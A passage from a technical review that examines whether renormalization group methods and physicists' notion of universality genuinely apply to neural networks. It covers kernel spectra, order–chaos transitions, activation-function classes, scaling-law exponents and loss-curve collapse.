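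Ranks are whole numbers, so doubling them leaves only even ranks, and the stretched spectrum has gaps that the original did not have. Peraza Coppola and colleagues deal with the gaps by constructing an auxiliary theory with a continuous range of modes, but the gaps still affect the interaction. The interaction's effects that come from average errors, which vary smoothly with rank, grow with the full exponent, 2β. Those that come from the random fluctuation of a mode, which is correlated only with itself, grow more slowly by a factor of ℓ.

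Peraza Coppola and colleagues therefore give U a scaling interval, from 2β − 1 to 2β, instead of a single exponent, or scaling dimension. For α = 1 and β = 2 the interval runs from 3 to 4, so a step with ℓ = 2 multiplies the effects of U by between 8 and 16. A perturbation is strictly relevant if its whole interval lies above zero and strictly irrelevant if the whole interval lies below. An interval that contains zero doesn't determine whether the perturbation is relevant or irrelevant. More complicated interactions can have wider intervals.

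The size of the gaps depends on how far the flow has gone, so ℓ appears explicitly in the flow equations. The step therefore changes as it is repeated, a serious departure from the RG of a magnet. As a result, the theory has no counterpart to the nontrivial fixed point of the two-dimensional Ising model, only curves on which r or U momentarily stops changing, and these curves move as the flow proceeds. Around the Gaussian fixed point, however, the theory comes closer than any other version of the analogy to meeting the checklist for a literal RG.

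### Discarding data instead of modes

*Bayesian Renormalization* (Berman, Klinger and Stapleton, 2023) defines scale by how easily data can tell two models apart, as measured by the Fisher information matrix I. If two models' parameters differ by a small amount δ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions is about ½ Σ I_ij δ_i δ_j. After T observations, the remaining uncertainty about the parameters is roughly Gaussian with covariance I^(−1)/T. With 100 observations, the uncertainty is about 0.01 for a parameter with Fisher information 100 and about 1 for a parameter with Fisher information 0.01.

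Learning from data narrows the distribution of trained networks. Berman and colleagues reverse this process by discarding observations, which widens the distribution and blurs the differences between models, starting with those that were hardest to detect. *The Inverse of Exact Renormalization Group Flows as Statistical Inference* (Berman and Klinger, 2022) provided the basis for this by treating a continuous form of the RG as Bayesian inference in reverse. Stiff parameters, which have high Fisher information, take the place of relevant couplings, and sloppy parameters, which have low Fisher information, take the place of irrelevant ones. This notion of scale doesn't require a lattice or a distance between variables, so it applies to any statistical model.

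As a practical test, Berman and colleagues trained a small autoencoder on handwritten digits and deleted the encoder weights whose Fisher information fell below a cutoff. The network still worked well after losing more than half of its 15,680 encoder weights. Up to a cutoff of about 0.1, this method did less damage than deleting weights at random or deleting the smallest ones. Soon after that point, deleting the smallest weights became the better method.

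The experiment supports Fisher information as a guide to which weights can be removed from a network. It is a limited test of renormalization because the procedure deletes weights without rescaling and without adjusting the remaining weights to compensate. In the Ising chain, the change from K to K′ provides that compensation.

The two approaches also run in different directions. Bayesian renormalization starts from the model that generated the data and moves towards something like an untrained network as observations are removed. Howard and colleagues point out that this flow keeps the part that is hardest to learn. Their own flow starts from networks trained on a fixed amount of data and keeps the learnable part.

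### How much feature learning the theory contains

The Gaussian theory describes the lazy regime, so it contains no feature learning, and neither does Howard and colleagues' calculation. Peraza Coppola and colleagues include feature learning only through U, as a weak correction for finite width. Even then, U affects the average prediction mainly by changing the effective value of P/κ from one rank to the next, while the eigenmodes stay the same.

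For some finite networks, an even simpler correction works well. Baglioni, Keup and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, studied fully connected networks with about as many neurons per layer as training examples. In their approximation, finite width multiplies the whole kernel by a single number Q, the product of one factor per layer. For the average prediction, this is equivalent to dividing κ by Q. With Q = 4, the threshold in the earlier example moves from 10 to 20, and the network learns 50% of mode 20 instead of 20%. The order of the modes does not change. On simple image tasks, such as telling cars from planes, the theory matched the errors of networks with 200 neurons per layer and up to about ten layers far better than the infinite-width theory did.

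Multiplying a kernel by a number is a very limited kind of feature learning. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) notes that this scaling changes how strongly regularization affects each mode but does not rotate the feature directions or rescale them relative to one another. The paper adds that fully connected networks are not thought to learn strong representations on these image sets, which would explain why a single number is enough. For convolutional networks, Baglioni and colleagues need a matrix with an entry for each pair of image patches, which can change the kernel's shape.

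Their simulations also show where the smooth theory fails. In ReLU networks with six or more layers, little noise, and 2.5 times as many examples as neurons per layer, the training and test errors suddenly dropped well below the prediction. Before the drop, the networks spent a long time in a temporary state whose errors matched the theory. The drop became sharper in larger networks with the same ratio of examples to neurons, so it is not just an effect of small size.

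Theories of kernel adaptation also allow the kernel to change shape in response to the labels. *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning* (2025) shows that adaptation and simple rescaling agree on the training data for a two-layer linear network under certain conditions. They can differ in deep nonlinear networks. *Critical feature learning in deep neural networks* (2024) correctly predicted how the kernels of such networks adapt to the target, which the rescaling theories in its comparison do not capture. In *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026), each layer builds a new kernel from the features of the previous layer that correlate best with the label.

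Such adaptation undermines the use of rank as a scale. Suppose the target consists only of mode 20 in the earlier example, with eigenvalue 0.0025, and training adds 0.5 to that eigenvalue. The network then learns 98% of the mode, whose rank moves from 20 to 2. An RG calculation based on the original kernel would have removed this mode as unlearnable. One could compute the adapted kernel first and use its eigenmodes as the scale, but feature learning would then be complete before the RG flow began.

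In the rich regime, making the network wider does not restore the Gaussian starting point either. *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (2025) describes the signals inside such a network as non-Gaussian even at infinite width.

Other limits of the theory are easier to repair. Peraza Coppola and colleagues average over training sets using an approximation that makes the predicted training and test errors identical. Kramp, Lindner and Helias (2026), in *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression*, keep the differences between training sets and follow the errors over time. Their theory describes how the test error can fall and then rise again, which is why stopping training early can help. But it too covers regression on fixed features with a power-law spectrum.

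It is also unclear whether kernel rank is the right scale for networks trained on language. Greenspan and colleagues point out that the levels at which a language model organizes text, from grammar to topic, need not match the order of the kernel eigenmodes. Peraza Coppola and colleagues have not yet compared their predicted corrections with the learning curves of real networks.

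## Universality in the physicist's sense, and the networks that show it

In machine learning, "universal" often means only that different networks give similar results. Physicists use the word for a narrower claim, and their definition can be turned into tests. The systems must differ in their microscopic details. They must share critical exponents, and their curves must coincide once a few system-specific factors are removed (Tamai and colleagues call these metric factors). A mechanism must explain which differences matter. The claim must also be able to fail, with some systems belonging to another class. The Ising model passes these tests. Changing the strength of its bonds shifts the critical temperature but not the exponent ν, whereas going from two dimensions to three changes ν.

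### What the mechanism adds

Philosophers have argued about why the mechanism is needed. Batterman and Rice claimed in 2014 that listing the features a simple model shares with a real fluid does not explain why the model works. An explanation must also show why the details the model omits make no difference, and the RG does this by showing that they shrink under the flow. Lange replied in 2015 that this account misses the direction of explanation, because belonging to the same universality class is a symmetric relation, yet the model helps explain the fluid but not the reverse. He also argued that membership in a class is itself a shared feature, so the account may reduce to the one it was meant to replace.

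Lange's objections concern what kind of explanation this is, but the calculation is still needed. If two architectures reach similar accuracy and nobody has shown that their differences fade, there is little reason to expect a third to reach that accuracy too. Greenspan and colleagues leave open how much universality classes constrain what a network does.

### Adding random numbers

The central limit theorem is the simplest case in which one can watch the details fade. Take a random number with mean zero, add an independent copy and divide by √2. The addition merges two variables into one and the division restores the variance, so this is a coarse-graining followed by a rescaling. The cumulants of a distribution are numbers that describe its shape, and they add when independent variables add. The nth cumulant k_n therefore becomes

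k_n′ = 2k_n/2^(n/2) = 2^(1−n/2) k_n.

At each step, the variance (n = 2) stays the same, the third cumulant shrinks to 71% of its previous value, and the fourth shrinks to half. A uniform variable with variance 1 has a fourth cumulant of −1.2, which shrinks to −0.15 after three steps, when the sum has eight terms. A Gaussian has no cumulants beyond the second, so it is a fixed point, and all the higher cumulants are irrelevant in the RG sense. A nonzero mean is relevant because it is multiplied by √2 at each step.

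The theorem can also fail. A Cauchy variable has such heavy tails that its variance is infinite, and the average of two independent copies has the same distribution as each copy, so repeated averaging never brings the distribution closer to a Gaussian.

The same argument gives the Gaussian limit of infinitely wide networks. Lesser and Chowdhury (2026), in *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks*, note that the limit holds for any weight distribution with a finite second moment. Weights drawn from a Gaussian, a uniform distribution or a coin toss give the same Gaussian process if their variances are equal. This limit passes the tests, but the flow runs with layer width, not depth. The flow also removes only the details of the weight distribution, so the kernel still depends on the activation function.

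### Two inputs at the order–chaos boundary

In Tamai and colleagues' work on untrained networks, depth corresponds to scale. They sent two inputs through a network with random weights and tracked ρ = 1 − c, where c is the correlation between the two representations. Physicists call ρ = 0 an absorbing state because ρ can never leave it. An epidemic also has an absorbing state, since the infection cannot return after the last patient recovers. The standard model with an absorbing state is directed percolation, in which each active site on a lattice may activate its neighbours or die out. Its mean-field version ignores the positions of the sites.

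For infinitely wide, fully connected networks with smooth activation functions, Tamai and colleagues derived the mean-field exponents β = 1 and ν = 1. At a small distance t into the chaotic phase, ρ settles at a value proportional to t after a number of layers proportional to 1/t. After rescaling, the curves of ρ against depth for various activation functions fell onto a single curve, except in the first few layers. Tamai and colleagues calculated the metric factors for this rescaling from each activation function rather than fitting them.

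A short RG calculation shows why the activation functions agree. On the boundary, one layer of a smooth network changes a small ρ to

ρ′ = ρ − κρ² + gρ³ + …,

where κ and g depend on the activation function. Treat two layers as one, and measure ρ in units half as large, so that r = 2ρ. To the same order, the two layers together give

r′ = r − κr² + ½(g + κ²)r³ + …

The coefficient κ is unchanged, and the distance between g and κ² has halved. If g starts at 5κ², it becomes 3κ², then 2κ², then 1.5κ². Every such network approaches the same fixed-point map, ρ′ = ρ/(1 + κρ), which depends on the activation function only through κ. Hu and Rudnick solved a problem of this kind exactly in 1982, in work on intermittent chaos.

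Away from the boundary, the first term is (1 + t)ρ. Two layers turn 1 + t into about 1 + 2t, so t doubles, which makes it relevant. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, adds another relevant perturbation. If the network switches off different neurons on two passes of the same input, each layer adds a small difference h to ρ. Two layers add 2h, which is 4h in the new units.

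The ReLU's kink at zero changes the leading correction from ρ² to ρ^(3/2). The unit of ρ must then shrink by a factor of four for κ to stay the same. The exponents follow from these factors and agree with those Fernandez Sarmiento (2026) obtained in *Dropout Universality* by expanding around the fixed point.

| | Smooth activation | Kinked activation |
|---|---|---|
| Decay of ρ with depth ℓ, on the boundary | 1/ℓ | 1/ℓ² |
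| Final ρ at a distance t into the chaotic phase | proportional to t | proportional to t² |
| Layers needed to settle, without dropout | 1/t | 1/t |
| Layers needed to settle on the boundary, with dropout | h^(−1/2) | h^(−1/3) |

Reducing h by a factor of 64 thus lets differences between inputs survive eight times as many layers in a smooth network, but only four times as many in a kinked one. (The dependence on t in the kinked column is partly formal, because an ordinary ReLU network without biases offers no way to vary t on its own.)

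This is a literal use of the RG, with a space of maps, a repeated step, a fixed point and a linearization. It also requires very little of the map. The textbook model of a population that reproduces and competes for food, x′ = (1 + t)x(1 − x), has the same exponents near t = 0, as does almost any smooth map with a quadratic term. The calculation tracks the similarity of two inputs through random weights and uses no information about what the inputs represent.

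### Exponents that tell classes apart

Many systems share β = 1 and ν = 1, so these values do little to identify a network's universality class. Finite networks allow a stricter test because their signals fluctuate from layer to layer. In *Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains*, Ghavasieh, Vila-Miñana and colleagues (2025) collected about four million avalanches in untrained tanh networks 3,000 layers deep. An avalanche is a run of layers in which the signal stays stronger than it was at the input, and its size is the excess summed across those layers. Avalanche frequency fell as a power law in both duration and size, with exponents of 1.53 for duration and 1.34 for size after extrapolation to infinite width.

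Mean-field directed percolation requires exponents of 2 and 1.5, so the networks failed this test, even though their average signal strength follows the static exponents of that class. The measured values are close to those of Barkhausen noise, the crackle a magnet makes when its regions flip in jerks. Experiments on Barkhausen noise give 1.50 ± 0.07 and 1.33 ± 0.05.

Ghavasieh (2025), in *Tuning Universality in Deep Neural Networks*, traced the difference to how the fluctuations scale. In directed percolation they are proportional to the square root of the activity, as in a population whose members reproduce and die independently. In a tanh network, halving a weak signal halves its fluctuations, so they are proportional to the signal itself. The logarithm of the signal then follows a random walk, and random-walk theory gives exponents of 3/2 and 4/3. Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift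 of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, found the same random-walk behaviour in the distance between two inputs.

Ghavasieh also simulated an activation function meant to produce the directed-percolation exponents, and obtained them. But with the listed coefficients, the square of the activation is negative for some inputs (about −2.5 × 10⁻⁷ at an input of −0.0005, for example), which is impossible for a real-valued function. The simulation therefore supports the equation but doesn't show that an ordinary network can reach the directed-percolation class.

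Multiplicative fluctuations also complicate the position of the boundary. Suppose each layer multiplies a squared distance by 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability. The average over many networks stays constant, but a typical network loses a quarter of the squared distance every two layers. A few networks that draw 1.5 unusually often keep the average up. Caesar calculated that finite width moves the boundary to larger weights for a typical network and to smaller weights for the average. On the infinite-width boundary, a typical tanh network with 64 neurons per layer shrinks the squared distance between similar inputs by a factor of 14 over a hundred layers. Tamai and colleagues had found that curves for widths from 50 to 400 coincide after rescaling, but their curves were averages over 10,000 networks.

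### Convolutional networks

Because convolutional filters are local, differences between two inputs can spread through space as well as depth. Tamai and colleagues found that convolutional networks follow directed percolation with its spatial exponents (β ≈ 0.28 and ν ≈ 1.73 in one dimension, β ≈ 0.58 and ν ≈ 1.29 in two). Their one-dimensional networks had 400 positions and 10 channels, the parallel sets of neurons at each position, and they averaged the results over a million runs. Their two-dimensional networks had 100 by 100 positions and five channels, and they used 4,000 runs.

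The rescaled curves coincided reasonably well, though they tilted apart somewhat in one dimension. The evidence is weaker than for the fully connected networks because Tamai and colleagues took the exponents from the literature instead of fitting them, chose the critical weight parameter to make the curves coincide, and used only tanh.

Their explanation also assumes that fluctuations are proportional to √ρ, as is usual for directed percolation. With a smooth activation function, however, a convolutional layer acts linearly on a sufficiently small difference between two inputs, just as a fully connected layer does, so the fluctuations should be proportional to ρ. In 2002, Ahlers and Pikovsky studied a similar transition, in which two spatially extended chaotic systems synchronize. They found directed percolation only when the local nonlinearity was very strong, and a different universality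 class otherwise. Determining the class for convolutional networks would require measuring the exponents without fixing them in advance, preferably for several activation functions.

Ghavasieh and colleagues also measured avalanches in three untrained ResNets, convolutional networks with connections that skip layers. The relation between avalanche size and duration was consistent with mean-field directed percolation, but they acknowledge that the power laws were less clean than in the fully connected networks.

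### Classes of activation functions

Roberts and Yaida sort activation functions by what happens to the strength of a single signal. Let q be the mean square of the weighted sums in a layer, and tune the weights so that a very weak signal neither grows nor shrinks to first order. For a smooth activation function that is zero at zero, the next layer then has

q′ = q + aq² + …

Lesser and Chowdhury give the coefficient as a = s₃/s₁ + ¾(s₂/s₁)², where s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the first three derivatives of the activation function at zero. It is −2 for tanh, −1 for sine, and ¾ for Swish, a smooth relative of the ReLU.

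If a is negative, q falls as 1/(|a|ℓ), whatever the strength of the input. After 100 layers, q is about 0.005 for tanh and 0.01 for the sine. It follows the same power law for both functions but differs by a metric factor, for the reason given in the argument about pairs of layers.

For the ReLU, the recursion for q is exactly linear, so a critical network preserves the strength of every input. Leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative values by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero, belong to the same class. Swish and the similar GELU form a third group, in which q approaches a nonzero value that depends on the function. Roberts and Yaida also list functions, including the sigmoid and softplus, that belong to no class because no choice of initial weights and biases makes them critical.

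This classification differs from the division into smooth and kinked functions. Tanh and Swish are both smooth, and they fall in the same class when one follows the correlation between two inputs, but in different classes when one follows the strength of a single input. Fernandez Sarmiento notes that the smooth–kinked division concerns regularity, not scale invariance. A universality class belongs to a particular transition and a particular flow, so "the universality class of tanh" is an incomplete description unless both are specified.

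Lesser and Chowdhury moved networks from one class to another by randomly assigning each neuron either tanh or Swish. For weak signals, the quadratic term should vanish when 91% of the neurons use Swish. In simulations with 500 neurons per layer and stronger inputs, the signal kept its strength when about 83% used Swish, a shift in the direction they had predicted. They describe the balanced network as scale-invariant, like a ReLU network, but this is only approximately true. Their coefficients leave a cubic term of about 1.1q³ at the weak-signal balance point, so larger signals still grow. They also found the best test performance on two image datasets near the transition, but those networks had only two hidden layers, too few for the differences in behaviour at large depth to develop.

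### What the exponents leave out

Tuning to the order–chaos boundary is not sufficient for good generalization because universality does not fix κ, which varies along the boundary even though the exponents stay the same. On the boundary of a smooth network, ρ eventually falls as 1/(κℓ), so κ determines how quickly the network loses information about how similar its inputs were. For tanh with biases of standard deviation 0.3, κ is about 0.23, which leaves ρ at about 0.04 after 100 layers.

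Tamai and colleagues calculated how this affects the tangent kernel of infinitely wide networks in the lazy regime. If κ times the depth is too small, the kernel barely distinguishes between inputs and training is slow. If the product is too large, the kernel has one value for an input paired with itself and a third of that value for any two different inputs, however similar they are. The network can then fit its training examples, but its prediction for a new input hardly depends on the input. Both networks are exactly critical and differ from a network that generalizes only by a metric factor.

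They inferred this from the kernel and did not train finite networks to check it. Experiments by others also indicate that the boundary is not enough. Ghavasieh and colleagues trained tanh networks with 300 layers of 300 neurons on handwritten digits. Training succeeded near the critical weight variance when the biases were very small, but failed at every weight variance they tried when the bias variance reached about 0.006.

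Caesar trained a hundred tanh networks at each of two points on the infinite-width boundary. Each network had 96 layers of 64 neurons and trained for two passes through the same kind of data. Average accuracy was 71% at the end of the boundary, where the network is almost linear, and 89% at a point further along, chosen to suit the depth. Part of the gain came from a different scaling of the first layer, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of position. Correcting the second point for finite width raised the accuracy to 90%, a difference within statistical error.

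### Gaussian stand-ins for random features

Another kind of universality in deep learning is exact but involves no RG. It concerns random-feature models, two-layer networks whose first layer keeps its random initial weights while the output layer trains. Hu and Lu proved in 2020 that, with Gaussian inputs, replacing the features with Gaussian variables that have the same covariances does not change the training and test errors. The result holds in the limit where the input dimension and the numbers of features and training examples all grow in proportion.

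For an odd activation function σ such as tanh, the replacement turns each feature σ(u) into

μ₁u + με,

where u is the neuron's weighted sum, scaled to variance 1, and ε is independent Gaussian noise. The constants are μ₁ = E[uσ(u)] and μ² = E[σ(u)²] − μ₁². For tanh, μ₁ is about 0.61 and μ about 0.17. Any other function that the theorem covers and that has the same two constants gives the same errors.

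The proof replaces the feature vectors of the training examples one at a time and shows that their total effect on the result vanishes. It requires no repeated coarse-graining, fixed point or critical exponent. The systems differ in their details, the theorem identifies which details matter, and universality can fail. But the systems share an error curve, so this is universality in the sense that probability theorists use for random matrices, not in the sense of critical phenomena.

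Since u is a linear function of the input, the replacement also shows that a model built from such features can learn only the linear part of its target. The rest of the target acts as noise.

Gaussian universality works because the output adds up many weakly dependent contributions, none of which dominates. It can fail when the data have a strong direction that helps determine the label. Suppose two classes have means of +1 and −1 along one direction, and examples scatter around each mean with a standard deviation of 0.8. If the scatter is Gaussian, the best classifier has an error rate of 10.6%. If each example instead lies exactly 0.8 above or below its class mean, the classes never overlap and the error is zero, even though the means and variances are the same. In 2024, Mai and Liao analysed a broad family of such structured data and proved that the error generally depends on more than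 the class means and covariances. They also derived the conditions under which replacing the data with Gaussian data remains valid.

Feature learning can create a strong direction even when the data have none. In 2022, Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues trained the first layer of a network for a single gradient step, then fitted the output layer. After a small step, the Gaussian replacement still worked, and the network could not outperform the best linear model. When the step grew with the square root of the width, the Gaussian replacement failed, and the first layer aligned with the target strongly enough for the network to outperform linear models on some tasks.

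### Before and after training

The best-established cases of universality in deep learning are in networks that have not yet learned features. The proofs and calculations assume random weights that are independent of the data and of one another, and training makes the weights depend on both.

Fernandez Sarmiento measured the effect in ReLU networks with 12 layers and very weak dropout. Before training, the average correlation between different photographs at the last hidden layer was 0.90, and the theory of random networks predicts that it would rise to 0.98 in a much deeper network. After 35 passes through the training data, the measured correlation had fallen to 0.76, so training had moved the representations away from the fixed point. Ghavasieh and colleagues also do not generally expect trained networks to stay near criticality, because a task introduces its own characteristic scales.

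As the amount of data grows, trained networks approach a Gaussian theory. This theory is a partial exception, but it treats feature learning as a weak correction.

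## Universality claims about scaling laws, representations and features

Few theorems cover networks whose features change strongly in training, so claims of universality about them rest mostly on measurement. Different models improve at similar rates, arrange the same inputs in similar ways and contain some of the same features. (The universal approximation theorem is a separate matter. It states that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, which concerns expressive power and not what networks learn.)

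### A proposed exponent of one third

Scaling laws are the natural place to look for universality because they have exponents. A language model's loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. As the number of training tokens D grows, the loss of a model of fixed size roughly follows

L = E + A·D^(−a),

where E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data. A similar law holds for the number of parameters N. Within one universality class, the exponents would agree and only the constants would differ.

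Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that current language models form such a class, with the loss

L = c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + L₀.

Here τ is training time (the sum of the step sizes), m is the width of the network and ℓ is its number of layers. Data and architecture affect only the coefficients. In a single pass over the data, training time is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so the exponent for D is also one third. The exponent for N is one third too at the best ratio of width to depth, because N is proportional to m²ℓ and both m and ℓ then grow as N^(1/3).

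A toy model explains the one third in the first term. In this model, a student network learns to copy a teacher that always picks the class with the highest score. The student turns its scores into probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials. Suppose the student already ranks the classes correctly and only the overall size B of its weights still has to grow. An input then adds much to the loss only if the teacher's top two scores are within about 1/B of each other. The fraction of such near ties is proportional to 1/B, and so is the loss. Gradient descent increases B at a rate proportional to the slope of the loss, which scales as 1/B², so B³ grows in proportion to time and the loss falls as t^(−1/3).

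This argument can be written as an RG calculation. Doubling the unit of B and multiplying the unit of time by eight leaves the equation dB/dt = c/B² unchanged. A correction g/B³ halves at each such step, so it is irrelevant. If the teacher's answers are slightly uncertain, B stops growing at a finite value B_max. The departure 1/B_max doubles at each step, so the teacher's uncertainty is relevant. The exponent also depends on how often near ties occur. It is 1/2 if their frequency falls to zero in proportion to the gap between the scores, and 1 if the gap has a minimum size. The toy model therefore has a universality class with exponent 1/3 and neighbouring classes with other exponents, which is the structure a physicist would want.

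This fits *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (2026), which uses "universal" only for an intermediate stretch of training. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) extends the mechanism to attention weights, which also come from a softmax.

In fits to four real language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, Liu and Gore let the time exponent vary and obtained values from 0.31 to 0.37. Two published fits to the 2022 Chinchilla models gave data exponents of 0.28 and 0.37. Liu and Gore acknowledge that the Pythia evidence for the width and depth terms is weaker because the models cover a limited range of sizes.

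### Exponents that depend on the text

A competing theory derives the data exponent from the statistics of the training text. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, start from the fact that a token helps to predict another token n places later, but less so as n grows. They find that the strength of this correlation falls as n^(−β). With P training tokens, the sampling error is proportional to P^(−1/2), so a model can detect correlations only up to a distance proportional to P^(1/(2β)). The uncertainty about the next token, given the n before it, approaches its limit as n^(−γ). If the model quickly learns to use everything within its reach, the excess loss falls as

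P^(−γ/(2β)).

Both exponents can be measured without fitting a learning curve. For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, γ is 0.325 and β is 0.88, so the predicted data exponent is 0.185. For Wikipedia articles it is 0.141. The learning curves of small transformers agreed with both predictions. Cagnetta and colleagues also plotted the loss for each context length n. Multiplying the loss by n^γ and dividing the amount of data by n^(2β) brought these curves together, which is a stricter test than matching the slope alone.

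They call architectures that learn in this way a "universality class". Architectures in the class would share an exponent on any given dataset but differ in their constants. Shallow networks and kernel methods would fall outside it because they learn too slowly within the available context. The dataset plays a role like that of spatial dimension in a magnet. But β and γ can take any value, so each body of text may have its own exponent. This alone doesn't rule out universality, since a few known physical models have exponents that vary continuously with a marginal coupling. But it does make the shared behaviour much more limited than a single exponent for all language models. The field-theory account in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks* also takes its exponents from the data, through the kernel's spectrum.

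The two theories predict different gains from more data. A hundredfold increase in data removes 57% of the excess loss if the exponent is 0.185, and 78% if it is one third. Liu and Gore suggest that data-dependent exponents describe early training, when the output probabilities are still spread out, and that the one-third law applies later. Cagnetta and colleagues tested contexts of only a few tens of tokens, so their results do not rule out such a change.

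Power laws in the data are not necessary for a scaling law. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, trained two-layer transformers to predict random walks on a randomly connected graph with about 8,000 nodes. Neither the graph nor the walks had any power-law structure, yet the loss followed power laws in both model size and data. They then used sequences that resemble language more and more closely:

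| Training sequences | Exponent for model size | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
| Random walks on a random graph | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Text generated from the frequencies of token pairs | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text generated by a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text generated by a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Web text | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

The scaling law keeps the same form, but its exponents vary, with the exponent for model size changing by a factor of two. A renormalization account would have to explain these changes as moves between universality classes, and no calculation has done so yet.

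Fitting choices add to the uncertainty. Barkeshli and colleagues found that leaving out the irreducible loss can reduce an estimated exponent by more than half. When they fitted the Chinchilla data separately for each model size, the data exponent mostly fell between 0.3 and 0.6, with a mean of 0.41. Liu and Gore fitted the same data with a fixed exponent of one third. Both fits look reasonable, so these data cannot establish that the exponent is universal.

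The smooth curve may also combine many separate events. According to *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026), the losses on individual tokens drop in a similar way when aligned by the time the model learns each token. The overall curve then depends mainly on how many tokens the model learns at each stage. Changing the training data based on these learning times made the validation loss fall 11% faster, though a faster fall can come from a better coefficient or a better exponent.

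### Changing the optimizer or the architecture

Changing the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, gives a cleaner test because the data can stay the same. *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling* (Lee, Basil and colleagues, 2026) compares seven optimizers on the softmax toy model, with 128 classes and 32 input dimensions. It splits the loss into a part due to weights that are still too small and a part due to weights that point in the wrong direction. Under plain gradient descent on small batches, these parts fell with exponents of 0.35 and 0.33, respectively. Under Adam, which rescales each weight's update according to its past gradients, the exponents were 0.48 and 0.08.

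The optimizers therefore differ in how the loss falls during a run. But when Lee and colleagues chose the best learning rate for each amount of data, the final loss fell with an exponent of 0.341 for both. Across the seven optimizers, twice the size exponent plus the direction exponent was close to 1, so the squared size loss multiplied by the direction loss falls roughly as 1/t. Tuning the learning rate keeps the two losses in balance, so the cube of the total loss also falls as 1/t, which again gives an exponent of one third.

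Magnets that conserve total magnetization approach equilibrium with a different exponent from magnets whose spins can flip freely, even though both have the same equilibrium exponents. Similarly, the choice of optimizer in the toy model changes the exponent for a single run but not the exponent for the tuned result.

The division fails in another simple model. Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, measured how the loss of random-feature regression depends on model size. With a data spectrum resembling that of language, the scaling exponent was about 0.12 for gradient descent and 0.31 for the natural gradient, which adjusts each update to the curvature of the problem. Doubling the model size would lower the loss by about 8% with gradient descent and 19% with the natural gradient. They leave open whether the difference carries over to large language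 models.

Evidence on architecture is also mixed. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) lists a comparison of networks that predict forces between atoms, in which building rotational symmetry into the architecture changed the exponents for model size, data and compute. It also lists a 2022 study of machine translation in which the data exponent changed little with architecture, data filtering or added noise, but got worse when the training data included machine-translated text. Differences in symmetry also separate universality classes in physics, so the result on forces need not count against universality. No calculation yet predicts which changes alter the exponent.

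### One loss curve for many model sizes

A shared curve is stronger evidence than a shared exponent. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, looked for one in transformers with about 10 to 80 million parameters. The models predicted the next pixel in small generated images or the next character in records of chess games. Each model of size p trained for the time t* that makes the best use of computing power at that size. Qiu and colleagues then plotted

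ℓ(x) = [L(xt*) − L₀] / [L(t*) − L₀],

where x is the fraction of training completed and L₀ is the estimated irreducible loss.

The normalized loss curves for all model sizes nearly coincided, and they matched even more closely when the learning rate fell to zero by the end of training. For up to the last half of training, the normalized curves of different models varied less than the unnormalized curves of a single model trained with different random seeds. The curves match this closely partly because each run is divided by its own final loss. A run whose loss is high by chance late in training also tends to end with a higher loss, so the two deviations cancel.

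Even so, a small change in how training time scales can break the match. Qiu and colleagues had estimated that the best training time for the chess models grows as p^1.02. When they let it grow as p^1.2 instead, the final losses were only slightly worse, but the curves clearly separated.

Their explanation assumes that the loss is L₀ + t^(−μ) + p^(−ν). The best use of computing power keeps the two power-law terms in the ratio r = ν/μ, so that

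ℓ(x) = (r·x^(−μ) + 1)/(r + 1).

The result doesn't depend on model size. If μ and ν are both ½, for instance, every model's excess loss after a quarter of its training is 1.5 times its final value. The shared curve follows from the power laws, which the calculation assumes. Qiu and colleagues suggest that one might instead derive the scaling laws from the collapse, much as the RG explains both universality and power laws.

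The collapse meets several of the physicist's tests. The curves coincide after rescaling, the collapse can fail, and a calculation explains the roles of size and training time. But the curves all come from one model family at different sizes. Qiu and colleagues point out that another dataset, architecture or training algorithm has its own curve. They compare this to magnets of different sizes, whose magnetization curves also coincide after rescaling but depend on how the lattice is connected. Physicists call this collapse across sizes finite-size scaling. It is exact and useful, but it doesn't show that different materials, or different architectures, belong to one universality class.

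Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, found the same effect in language models with 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters. It appeared only when models of different sizes had the same number of training tokens per parameter, the same learning-rate schedule, and the same fraction of training over which the optimizer effectively averages its updates. The Llama-2 models, for which these quantities vary, do not share a curve. The common curve is also useful for monitoring training, since a numerical fault in one run caused a departure from it well before the loss itself began to rise.

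However, Bergsma and colleagues got the best match without subtracting the irreducible loss (L₀ = 0), whereas Qiu and colleagues needed to subtract it. Under the two-power-law formula, leaving it in should prevent an exact match. It also makes an approximate match easier, because a constant common to all the models moves every ratio closer to 1. The large-scale result may therefore be less precise than it looks, or have a partly different cause.

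### Representations that grow more alike

In 2024 Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as models become larger and more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one model is trained only on images and another only on text. In one test they took captioned pictures, found the ten nearest neighbours of each picture in an image model and of each caption in a language model, and counted how many neighbours the two lists had in common. Better language models shared more neighbours with the image models, up to about 16%.

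With 1,024 pictures, unrelated representations would share about 1% of their ten neighbours. An overlap of 16% is far above chance, but more than eight in ten neighbours still differ.

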